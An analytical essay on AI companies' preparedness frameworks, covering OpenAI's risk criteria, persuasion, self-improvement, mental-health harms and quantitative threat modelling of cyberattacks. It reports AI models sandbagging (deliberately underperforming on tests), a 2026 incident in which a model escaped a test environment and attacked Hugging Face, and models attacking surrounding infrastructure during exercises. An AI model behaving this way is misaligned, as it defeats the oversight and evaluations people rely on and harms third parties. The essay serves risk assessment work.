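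However, a danger can be grave even if no test for it exists. Radium was harmful before anyone could measure a safe dose. The criterion also gives a company a reason not to fund tests, because it never has to track a danger it can't measure. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, can make every other measurement unreliable, yet the difficulty of measuring it helps keep it off the tracked list.

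OpenAI already has a partial answer for dangers that are hard to measure. If it can't overcome sandbagging, it may assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do, and it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The company could extend that rule to grave dangers that have a well-developed threat model but no good test, and require safeguards until someone shows that they are unnecessary. This would be expensive, and applying it to every conceivable danger would stop all releases. Still, measurability seems to be the right condition for setting a test score but not for deciding whether a danger deserves safeguards.

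The **severe** criterion excludes most crime and most accidents. The beta framework referred to the death or severe harm of "many individuals", so the later figure of thousands is more definite. OpenAI doesn't say whether the thousands have to come from one event, though its governance framework specifies a single incident for its lower threshold of 50 deaths. The severe criterion largely repeats the first, since both require a plausible route to severe harm.

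A risk is **net new** if people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Some states could already make biological weapons, so a model that only helped them do that wouldn't meet the criterion, but a model that let a student make one would. But an analyst can make almost any harm count as net new by imagining a poorer or less skilled attacker. Fraud at a tenth of the usual cost counts, for example, and only the severity criterion excludes it.

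OpenAI's example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Using a fixed year prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.5. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but a comparison with 2021 shows that the chance has risen to about 11% after six models.

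A 2021 baseline gets harder to reproduce every year. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and volunteers in a control group may have learned from chatbots for years. Laboratory services and defences have changed too, so some of the difference from 2021 may not come from the model. OpenAI also uses other baselines. It compares self-improvement with its researchers' work in 2024, and when it decides on safeguards it may count rivals' models as part of the existing risk. A model could raise the risk a great deal compared with 2021 but very little compared with last month. The comparison with 2021 shows how far AI in general has raised the risk, while the comparison with last month shows how much this release would raise it.

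The last criterion, **instantaneous or irremediable**, requires that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible remedy exists. It excludes slow harms that a society can notice and correct, where a company can more safely learn from experience. But people often fail to correct a harm they could in principle correct, because they get used to it or can't agree on its cause.

### Tracked and research categories

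OpenAI measures the abilities in its tracked categories at every deployment the framework covers. It sets thresholds for these abilities and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses one. For abilities in its research categories, it commits to developing threat models, working on ways to measure the danger, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The SAG receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework.

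Some research categories cover abilities that do no direct harm but could defeat the protections against other harms. OpenAI lists possible responses to these. For example, if a model rated High or Critical in a tracked category can also undermine safeguards, the argument that it is safe has to account for that. But the research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so a worrying result in one doesn't block a release the way a result in a tracked category can.

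The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests the distinction can matter. Breaking into a company's systems takes cyber skill, which OpenAI tracked, but escaping a test environment and continuing without direction looks closer to undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had listed for research. Its monitoring at the time focused on what it considered the riskiest work and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. Moving a danger to the tracked list wouldn't have been enough if nobody was monitoring the run. That August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

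Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates to 2023. But the five criteria and the research categories are from 2025, so the rewrite could affect fairly new ideas as well as old ones.

### Persuasion

When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, it said that the subject did not fit the five criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards that show where media came from and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

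Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies lowering a risk's priority just as their models approach it. But a safety researcher who didn't work for OpenAI and asked to remain anonymous called it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is hard to test before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical or biological attack.

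He is right about the risk, though persuasion isn't especially hard to measure. Goldman and Kahn mention that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot got people to question conspiracy theories. It is harder to show how a result like that would lead to thousands of deaths. An election result has many causes, and the same persuasive skill could be used to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. A persuasion score therefore doesn't closely track severe harm, at least so far.

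Mowshowitz's best objection is to the last criterion. If a model persuaded people of something harmful, they might not want it undone and might resist attempts to stop the model. A remedy that exists in principle would then be useless. This scenario requires a model much more persuasive than ordinary propaganda, but preparedness teams are supposed to think about such models before they exist.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds to stop tracking persuasion, but those grounds don't explain why the company also left it off the research list, which is meant for dangers that fail the criteria for tracking. The later governance framework covers manipulation, but OpenAI wrote three tiers of risk for each of the other categories and none for manipulation.

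### Nuclear weapons and self-improvement

OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risk on its research list, and its reasoning depends on what stops people from building a weapon. Basic information about bomb design is public, but the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder also needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, so a model could explain a great deal of physics to a terrorist group without helping it obtain enriched uranium.

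OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. This argument is about measurement and would hold even if the danger were serious. A government with the right clearances could run tests that a company can't. OpenAI says it will work with national security officials, and it already tests whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons. Mowshowitz disliked most of the other removals but could accept this one. The reasoning is weaker for radiological weapons, since a device that scatters radioactive material needs neither fissile material nor ballistics. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work informs its work on radiological weapons, and that it puts nuclear research first because the harm would probably be much greater.

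In 2025, OpenAI split up the beta framework's "model autonomy" category and began tracking self-improvement separately, because AI that speeds up AI research could produce a rapid rise in abilities that is hard to follow. OpenAI calls this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and says it has distinct tests for it. It left autonomous replication on the research list because the threat model was not "sufficiently mature". Mowshowitz disagreed, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as a sign that models were already close to that ability.

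OpenAI seems to have applied its criteria more loosely to self-improvement than to persuasion. It calls the consequences of faster AI research "hard-to-predict", which is odd for a danger that must have an identifiable causal pathway. The pathway is that new dangers could arrive faster than the company can test for them. That is a good reason to track self-improvement. Tracking it also shows that OpenAI will act on a threat model with vague final steps if the early ones are worrying enough, and a critic could fairly ask it to do the same for other risks.

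### Users' mental health

*OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Altman named users' mental health alongside cybersecurity when he advertised the job in December 2025. The framework then in force included mental health on neither of its two lists. His concern followed a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and lawsuits by several families over deaths. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a later Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations. It cautions that these links don't prove that the chatbot caused any of them.

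Tests of how models handle mental health and emotional reliance already exist, so measurement isn't the main obstacle. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for both and reported that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. A later benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations with marking criteria written by psychologists and psychiatrists. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose its own model as the marker and published the results. These tests measure how a model tends to respond to a distressed person, but the framework's criterion calls for tests of what a model is able to do. Those are better suited to assessing the risk from a weapon-maker looking for help than the risk to a user who never meant any harm.

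Scale is harder to judge. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so one grave injury for every 300,000 users would mean 3,000 grave injuries, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if separate cases count together. Nobody has shown that the true rate is close to that. But a rate that low would be easy to miss, and an analyst who considers only single disasters wouldn't look for it.

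The last criterion gives the best reason for leaving mental health to other teams. Although a death is irremediable, a company may be able to correct the pattern behind it. OpenAI could study the cases, retire GPT-4o, the model involved, and report that its successor flattered users much less. A company can't do that after a pandemic has started. The objection is that the first victims provide the warning, and fixing the product doesn't remedy what happened to them. Someone at OpenAI still needs to forecast this kind of harm before each release, whether or not they work in preparedness.

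### How other companies choose

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It apparently thought the threat model was good enough to write down, even though measurement of manipulation was at an early stage. It also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones in some domains.

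Anthropic takes a broader view of what it has to assess. One aim of its policy is to ensure that its models' benefits to the world outweigh their downsides. GovAI explains that Anthropic's Risk Reports have to assess overall risk, which goes further than the usual account of a model's test results. This should let an analyst discuss a danger that has no benchmark. But an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a yes or no on five criteria, and a company under pressure could adjust it more easily.

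Meta starts from outcomes, which suits cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons because the analyst can describe the catastrophe first and work backwards. Self-improvement fits this method badly because it is an ability that could lead to many different catastrophes or to none. OpenAI applies its criteria to abilities, which is why its list could include self-improvement.

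## Building a threat model for misuse

Whether a company starts from abilities or from outcomes, an analyst has to explain how a particular kind of attacker would use the model to cause harm. For misuse, the analyst first chooses the classes of attacker, then breaks the harm into steps and finds the step that stops most attempts. Next, the analyst determines which steps AI makes easier, and for which attackers. The analyst can estimate the harm only after doing this, and outside experts should then look for flaws in the estimate.

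OpenAI publishes only summaries of its threat models, so the most detailed public examples of threat modeling are research papers, mostly about cyberattacks.

### Choosing the attackers

Analysts sort attackers into classes because different attackers fail at different steps. An amateur may be unable to write an exploit, while an intelligence agency can write one but has to worry about exposure. RAND, an American think tank, uses a scale that runs from OC1, for attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

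*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines this scale with lists of targets and types of attack. Its examples allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. SaferAI, the research organisation behind the paper, then applied the method with outside collaborators in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They kept nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped scenarios that were unrealistic, almost the same as another, or unlikely to change much with AI.

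Dropping unrealistic scenarios is risky in preparedness work. Murray and colleagues left out amateurs attacking critical infrastructure because amateurs usually can't, but a preparedness team is looking for attacks that people can't carry out yet. Such attacks are hard to model, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because if nobody attempts one today, the baseline number of attackers is zero and there is nothing to multiply. The analyst has to guess how many people would start trying, which is much harder than guessing how far an existing number would grow. Including these attackers with a very wide range for their number is probably still better than leaving them out, since that assumes the number will stay at zero.

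### Steps and bottlenecks

The analyst works backwards from the harm, asking at each point what must have happened just before. For cyberattacks, the analyst can take many of these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. SaferAI's team included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

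Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests, and they show more exactly where a defence would help. But Murray and colleagues point out that continuing to divide the steps has drawbacks. An expert who judges whether a state could break into a network draws on everything they know about such cases, including methods that nobody has listed. If the analyst splits the question into particular methods, the estimate leaves out the unlisted ones. Experts who judge the fragments separately may also each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure describes none of them.

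The attack on the power grid has five steps. This table gives invented numbers for the chance that an attacker completes each step after completing all the earlier ones.

| Step | Criminal gang | Amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target it can reach | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Find a flaw | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Write an exploit | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Move through the network | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cut the power | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All five steps | 0.006 | 0.0000012 |

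The gang succeeds in 0.6% of its attempts, and its bottleneck is writing the exploit. If a model triples the chance of completing that step, from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate also triples, to 1.8%. If the model instead raises the chance of moving through the network from 60% to 90%, the overall rate grows by only half, to 0.9%.

The weakest step matters because it has the most room to improve. Tripling any step's probability of success would triple the total, but no probability can exceed 1. Perfect help with moving through the network could therefore multiply the total by at most 1.7, compared with ten for the exploit. For the same reason, SaferAI didn't ask its experts how AI would affect steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

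Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks by cost instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they drew on records of real break-ins and asked experts for the relative cost of each phase in past attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's total resources.

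Estimating the time and money an attack takes can reveal effects of AI that estimating its probability of success can miss. An intelligence agency that spends six months on an exploit may succeed nearly every time, so AI can hardly raise its chance of success. But if AI cuts that time to a week, the agency can go after many more targets. An analyst who works with probabilities has to remember to count the time saved as extra attempts.

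### Which steps AI eases, and for whom

An amateur in the table has about one chance in 830,000 of succeeding. Suppose a new model gives both gangs and amateurs a 0.3 chance of writing the exploit. The gang's overall chance triples, while the amateur's rises 300-fold. The amateur is still fifty times less likely to succeed than the gang, so whether amateurs now matter depends on how many there are.

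Asking whether a model "helps with exploits" is therefore too vague. The model might help a beginner a great deal and a professional not at all, or the reverse, for example if only a professional can spot the mistakes in what it writes. Across their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish greater skill from greater speed and scale, and treat the new threats that autonomous systems could create as a third category. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a thousand personal emails may be no more skilled than before, but can reach far more victims. In a threat model, greater skill raises the probabilities in the chain, and greater scale raises the number of attempts. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity allows for both, since it covers removing the bottlenecks to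 "scaling" cyber operations. A team has to test whether a given model makes a step easier.

### From the chain to a yearly figure

To turn the chain into an estimate of harm, the analyst adds up the classes of attacker:

Expected yearly harm = Σ (number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm per success)

The Σ means the analyst does the multiplication for each class and adds up the results. Suppose 20 gangs each make five attempts a year, and a successful attack costs $2 billion. The gangs then carry out 20 × 5 × 0.006 = 0.6 successful attacks a year, for $1.2 billion of expected harm. If 1,000 amateurs each make two attempts, they add only about $5 million.

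With the new model, the harm from gangs rises to $3.6 billion and the harm from amateurs to $1.44 billion. Amateurs go from less than half a percent of the total to more than a quarter, although little in the table suggested that they would matter. The total grows by about $3.8 billion, which is the harm AI adds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same difference between harm with and without AI, and also adjusts for how a company releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less than 1. Published weights can count as more than 1, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safety training.

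The formula resembles an older method called FAIR, which some companies already use to estimate their own cyber risk. FAIR combines how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. But as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it was designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and it can't trace how a particular AI ability makes a particular route of attack possible.

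An analyst also has to state what counts as the event, such as a single attempt or a year of attempts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that has a low chance of causing harm in any one interaction but a much higher chance of causing some harm over a year. In the example above, each attempt by a gang has a 0.6% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the gangs' 100 yearly attempts succeeds is about 45%. Both figures are correct, but a board shown only the smaller one could underestimate the risk.

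### When multiplying goes wrong

Analysts can multiply the probabilities of the steps even when the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Anterola and colleagues note that this is the chain rule of probability. The product becomes unreliable when experts judge each step in isolation.

Suppose the analyst got the gang's 0.1 and 0.6 by asking about the average gang, but only half the gangs are skilled. Skilled gangs write a working exploit 20% of the time and then get through the network 90% of the time. The other half never write a working exploit, and would get through the network only 30% of the time if they had one. Since only skilled gangs reach the network, the correct probability for that step is 0.9. The attack therefore succeeds 0.9% of the time, which is 1.5 times the analyst's estimate.

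If a model now lets every gang write the exploit 30% of the time, an analyst who had corrected the network figure to 0.9 would expect the total to triple, to 2.7%. It only doubles, to 1.8%, because making the exploit easier also lets unskilled gangs reach the next step, where most of them get stuck.

One remedy is to split the gangs into two classes. Another is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it, so an attacker's skill can affect several steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds, but the networks require many more estimates. SaferAI's team used a simplified network in which each step depended only on the one before, and Anterola and colleagues ignored correlation between stages.

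AI may also help a little at every step. If it raises the gang's chance of completing each of the five steps by half, the attack becomes 7.6 times as likely to succeed, though a test of any single step would show only a moderate gain.

The number of attempts can also rise, because the crime is more profitable once exploits are easier to write. If the number of gangs doubles and each makes twice as many attempts, the expected harm rises twelvefold, to $14.4 billion, rather than threefold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They also model defenders in less detail than attackers, although grid operators would presumably react to the first blackout. The first omission lowers the estimate and the second raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

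An average also doesn't distinguish frequent harm from catastrophic harm. A crime that costs $1.2 billion every year has the same expected harm per year as an attack that happens once in a thousand years and costs $1.2 trillion. Only the second would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme cases separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

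### Where the numbers come from

Past cases give the baseline, but the records are poor. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely publicise their failures, which an analyst needs to calculate a success rate. Estimates of total damage also vary widely. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, while a 2026 estimate cited by Anterola and colleagues puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one covers more countries and includes spending on defence, but an analyst who used only reported losses would still start far too low.

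Intelligence on real misuse shows what attackers want from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across more than 20 countries. Some attackers researched known software flaws, while others polished fraudulent business emails or asked for help hiding from security software. From these and other records, the team chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. SaferAI's researchers began with the same list but found that some entries covered only part of an attack. Phishing, for example, explains how a criminal gains access but not what they do afterwards.

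Neither source shows what a better model would do for attackers, so analysts ask domain experts. In an ordinary meeting, a confident speaker can sway everyone else, and people tend to give ranges for their estimates that are too narrow. Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting judgements that is meant to limit both problems.

SaferAI uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses them, each expert revises privately, and the researchers combine the revised estimates. For every quantity, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share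 evidence and make people think harder, not to produce agreement.

That study covered one step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They asked the experts to imagine an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate how likely the group was to succeed with its help. Repeating the question with harder tasks gives a curve that links test scores to a probability in the threat model.

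The procedure is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its full study, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and it required 50 estimates from each person, in two rounds. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Researchers can involve far more people if they ask broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of a long list of AI risks might be over five years. This kind of survey can help a company decide which dangers deserve a threat model, but it can't show which step is the bottleneck.

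SaferAI's researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times with different experts produces a range of possible totals. Using only one expert's figures in each run avoids combining one person's pessimistic estimate for the exploit with another's optimistic estimates for the other factors.

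### Asking outsiders to attack the result

A finished threat model looks more convincing than it should, especially to the people who built it. Murray and colleagues tested whether one of their expert reviewers would notice false estimates. They gave him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and backed with false reasons, and he objected to all three. The test covered only one expert in one field, but it is simple enough for any preparedness team to copy.

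A missing route is harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer of the power-grid threat model says that a real gang would trick an employee into revealing a password, which works 20% of the time. The route already in the threat model, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, works only 4% of the time. If the gang can try both routes, it gets in about 23% of the time (1 − 0.96 × 0.8), and the whole attack succeeds 3.5% of the time instead of 0.6%. Tripling the chance of writing the exploit now raises the attack's overall chance of success by only about 28%. By leaving out the password route, the analyst had badly underestimated the danger from gangs and overestimated how much the AI model adds to it.

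Reviewers who start from a finished model may not think of the password, because they tend to anchor on the figures in front of them. SaferAI's researchers recognise this weakness in their own reviews and suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which takes more work. It would take less work to ask a reviewer to plan the attack before seeing the analyst's chain.

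### What the published cyber models found

In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised expected harm compared with no AI. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI could gather information about victims and write personalised emails. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks in Cybench and in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. After a year of rapid progress, today's AI is probably closer to that hypothetical, as Astra's Critical rating suggests.

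The largest cause of the increase varied by scenario. In some it was more attackers, and in others it was a higher chance of success or greater damage. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, the other factor in the formula. A team that measures only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss the largest cause in some scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, expected harm fell when attackers used AI. This is an odd result, because skilled attackers could stop using a tool that hindered them. It stems partly from how the estimates were made. The nine human experts covered only one scenario, so for the others the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled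 attackers. They also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the overall increase was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans weren't entirely consistent either, and one gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparison also suggests that teams should be wary of replacing scarce experts with simulated ones, at least for quantities that have no upper limit.

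In an older Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 hacking challenges aimed at the bottlenecks they had found, and it solved 11. They concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, but this is weak evidence about models in late 2026. A more lasting finding is that the model succeeded at 40% of attempts to avoid detection or attribution but only about 6% of attempts to exploit flaws. Most tests at the time focused on exploiting flaws, so a team that relied on them could have missed where the model was most useful.

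### Biological threats

The same method works for biological weapons in principle. OpenAI's five stages, from ideation to release, form a chain, and its "novice" is a class of actor. But the data are much worse than for cyberattacks, which happen constantly. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can calculate a success rate for each stage.

Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biology and decided there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate, so they used the formula to identify which evidence was missing. This seems the right choice, since a number would have looked more precise than the evidence justified.

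The lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues point out. If a kind of attack hadn't happened in 30 years, its yearly probability over that period was probably below 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit isn't very reassuring for an event that could kill millions, and it applies only to the years before the new model existed.

Analysts can also estimate what an experiment's result would imply about risk before anyone runs it. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray's team describes, ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to do the necessary laboratory work by ten percentage points. Once someone runs the experiment, analysts can put the result into an argument that reviewers have already examined.

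### Whether the numbers are worth having

Numbers make assumptions explicit. Two analysts might agree that a model gives "significant" help to attackers while one means a 20% increase and the other a tenfold one. If both write down an estimate for each step in their chains, they can find the step on which they disagree. Numbers also make mistakes easier to notice. If an analyst predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and the damage stays flat, something in the threat model is wrong, as Murray and colleagues argue. Finally, numbers allow comparison with other industries. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and comparing AI with that standard requires an estimate.

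The usual objection is that such estimates are falsely precise. Suppose each of the gang's five probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The chance of a successful attack could then be anywhere from about 0.02% to 16%, a range readers can't see if the report gives only "0.6%". The five errors are unlikely to all point the same way unless they have a common cause, but one expert's optimism could easily skew all five.

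A deeper objection is that analysts can't list every way a general-purpose AI might contribute to harm, and any route they miss gets a probability of zero. SaferAI's team acknowledges that it left out the usual allowance for unknown routes to keep its models simple. Engineers can do a reasonably good job of listing the ways a nuclear reactor might cause harm, and this difference is one reason Jackson and colleagues think the classical methods need considerable adaptation. They report no consensus from their workshop of 22 experts on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, although the EU's code of practice asks companies to use it.

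The estimates are also easy to manipulate. An analyst under pressure to approve a launch could lower each of the five probabilities by a fifth. No single change would look unreasonable, but together they would cut the estimated harm by two-thirds.

A reviewer can at least see and challenge those five figures, which isn't possible with the word "low". Analysts can also avoid false precision by giving ranges or by placing each risk in a broad band, as in one method that Jackson and colleagues describe. Comparisons are often more reliable than totals. If the other factors stay the same, tripling the chance of writing an exploit triples the expected harm whether there are 20 gangs or 200. But the number of gangs matters a great deal if the company wants to know whether expected harm exceeds $1 billion.

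A risk estimate doesn't cover routes that are missing from the threat model, so a company shouldn't base every decision on it. The nuclear industry combines probabilities for thousands of scenarios with conservative design and a separate, non-probabilistic analysis of a limited set of accidents, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). A preparedness team could likewise use its estimates to decide which step to test first, while still requiring strong security for the AI model's weights however low the estimated risk is.

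## Threat models in which the AI system is the actor

In a misuse threat model, somebody wants to cause harm. For example, a gang decides to attack a power grid, and the AI model only makes the job easier. When the AI system itself is the actor, it may cause a blackout even if nobody wants one, while working on a task that somebody gave it for ordinary reasons. The analyst has to explain how the system could get that far without anyone stopping it.

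OpenAI calls this danger loss of control, which it defines in its governance framework as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition covers a model that evades its developer or user, and one that does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

### What replaces the attacker

The analyst has to model four things together: whether the system could cause the harm (capability), whether it would try (propensity), what it can reach (opportunity), and whether anyone would notice and stop it in time (oversight). A model that is very good at hacking poses little threat on a computer with no network connection, while a much weaker model could do real damage if it had an administrator's password and nobody was watching.

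| Part | Misuse | AI system as the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A class of attacker, such as amateurs or gangs | One model in one setting, perhaps in thousands of copies |
| Why | Money, ideology, espionage | Propensity, including habits that training rewarded |
| Resources | Skill, money, time, helpers | Permissions, accounts, computing power, running time |
| What stops most attempts | A step the attacker can't complete | A step the model can't complete, or a control that blocks or catches it |
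| Baseline | The same attacker without AI | An earlier model, or the same model under tighter controls |

A model's propensity to break rules is harder to pin down than a criminal gang's motive, because it can change with the model's instructions, the difficulty of the task and how long the model is allowed to work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An analyst therefore can't rate a model's propensity as low without specifying the setting.

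In these threat models, the number of runs takes the place of the number of attackers. Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment an average of once in 10,000 runs. A tester who watches 100 runs will probably see no attempts. But if the company launches 30,000 runs, the chance of at least one attempt is about 95%. Cutting the rate a hundredfold lowers that chance to about 3%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may be false because the copies share the same tendencies and may be able to influence one another.

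OpenAI lists five claims a company might make to argue that a model won't cause severe harm by itself: the model can't carry out severely harmful tasks alone; it has good values that hold up in new situations; it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out; people and other AI systems would catch it; or the system it runs in gives it no means of acting. For a weak model, the first claim is enough. As models improve, that claim stops being true, and the company has to rely on the others, which are harder to prove because, for example, nobody can test a model's values in every new situation.

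Past cases would help analysts build these threat models, but until recently there were hardly any. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has now documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. Analysts could use a log to see which pathways have occurred in practice. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many runs had no incident.

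### AI self-improvement

In OpenAI's tracked category for self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI treats either of two things as a sign of this, an agent that is better than human research scientists at their job or a model that causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and can keep that up for several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks instead of about 20.

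OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to be sure that the pace was holding, it would have built about three new generations of models in the meantime, so any useful warning has to come from tests of the research agent itself.

At High, OpenAI requires strong security but no other safeguards specific to this category. The level is mainly meant to make the company prepare. By then, it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical, where it is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

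Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, caused by AI. This would probably give an earlier warning than a fivefold speed-up, though the two companies may not measure progress in the same way. Both have to separate the effect of AI from other changes, because a lab that doubles its staff and computing power should move faster even if its AI tools contribute nothing.

The pathway from faster research to severe harm has several steps, and people can reasonably dispute each of them.

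AI has to speed up research as a whole, which takes more than doing a lot of the work. Suppose engineering takes half the time in a typical project, and the other half goes to choosing questions, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. An AI that did all the engineering instantly would double the pace, which would meet Anthropic's standard if it lasted. It would still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, a fivefold speed-up, which requires cutting the time by 80%. Computing power may still limit the speed-up, because chips don't run faster for a more capable AI. But a better researcher wastes fewer experiments, so the same chips may produce more progress.

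Faster research then has to keep producing better models. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would make an initial burst of progress fade, but each new model is also a better researcher than the one before. Nobody can know in advance which effect will be stronger, so both companies have good reason to require that the acceleration lasts.

New abilities also have to arrive faster than people can check them. A safeguard that takes 20 weeks to build would be ready one generation later at the 2024 pace, but five generations later at the Critical pace. AI could also speed up safety work by writing tests and reading logs, but it can't do much to speed up a laboratory study with human volunteers. The company would also be relying on one AI system to check another when it was least sure of either.

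Faster research also means that a company gives up more progress when it pauses. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Two weeks is a tenth of a generation at the 2024 pace and half a generation at the Critical pace. A company that expects its rivals to keep going will be more reluctant to pause if it would lose half a generation.

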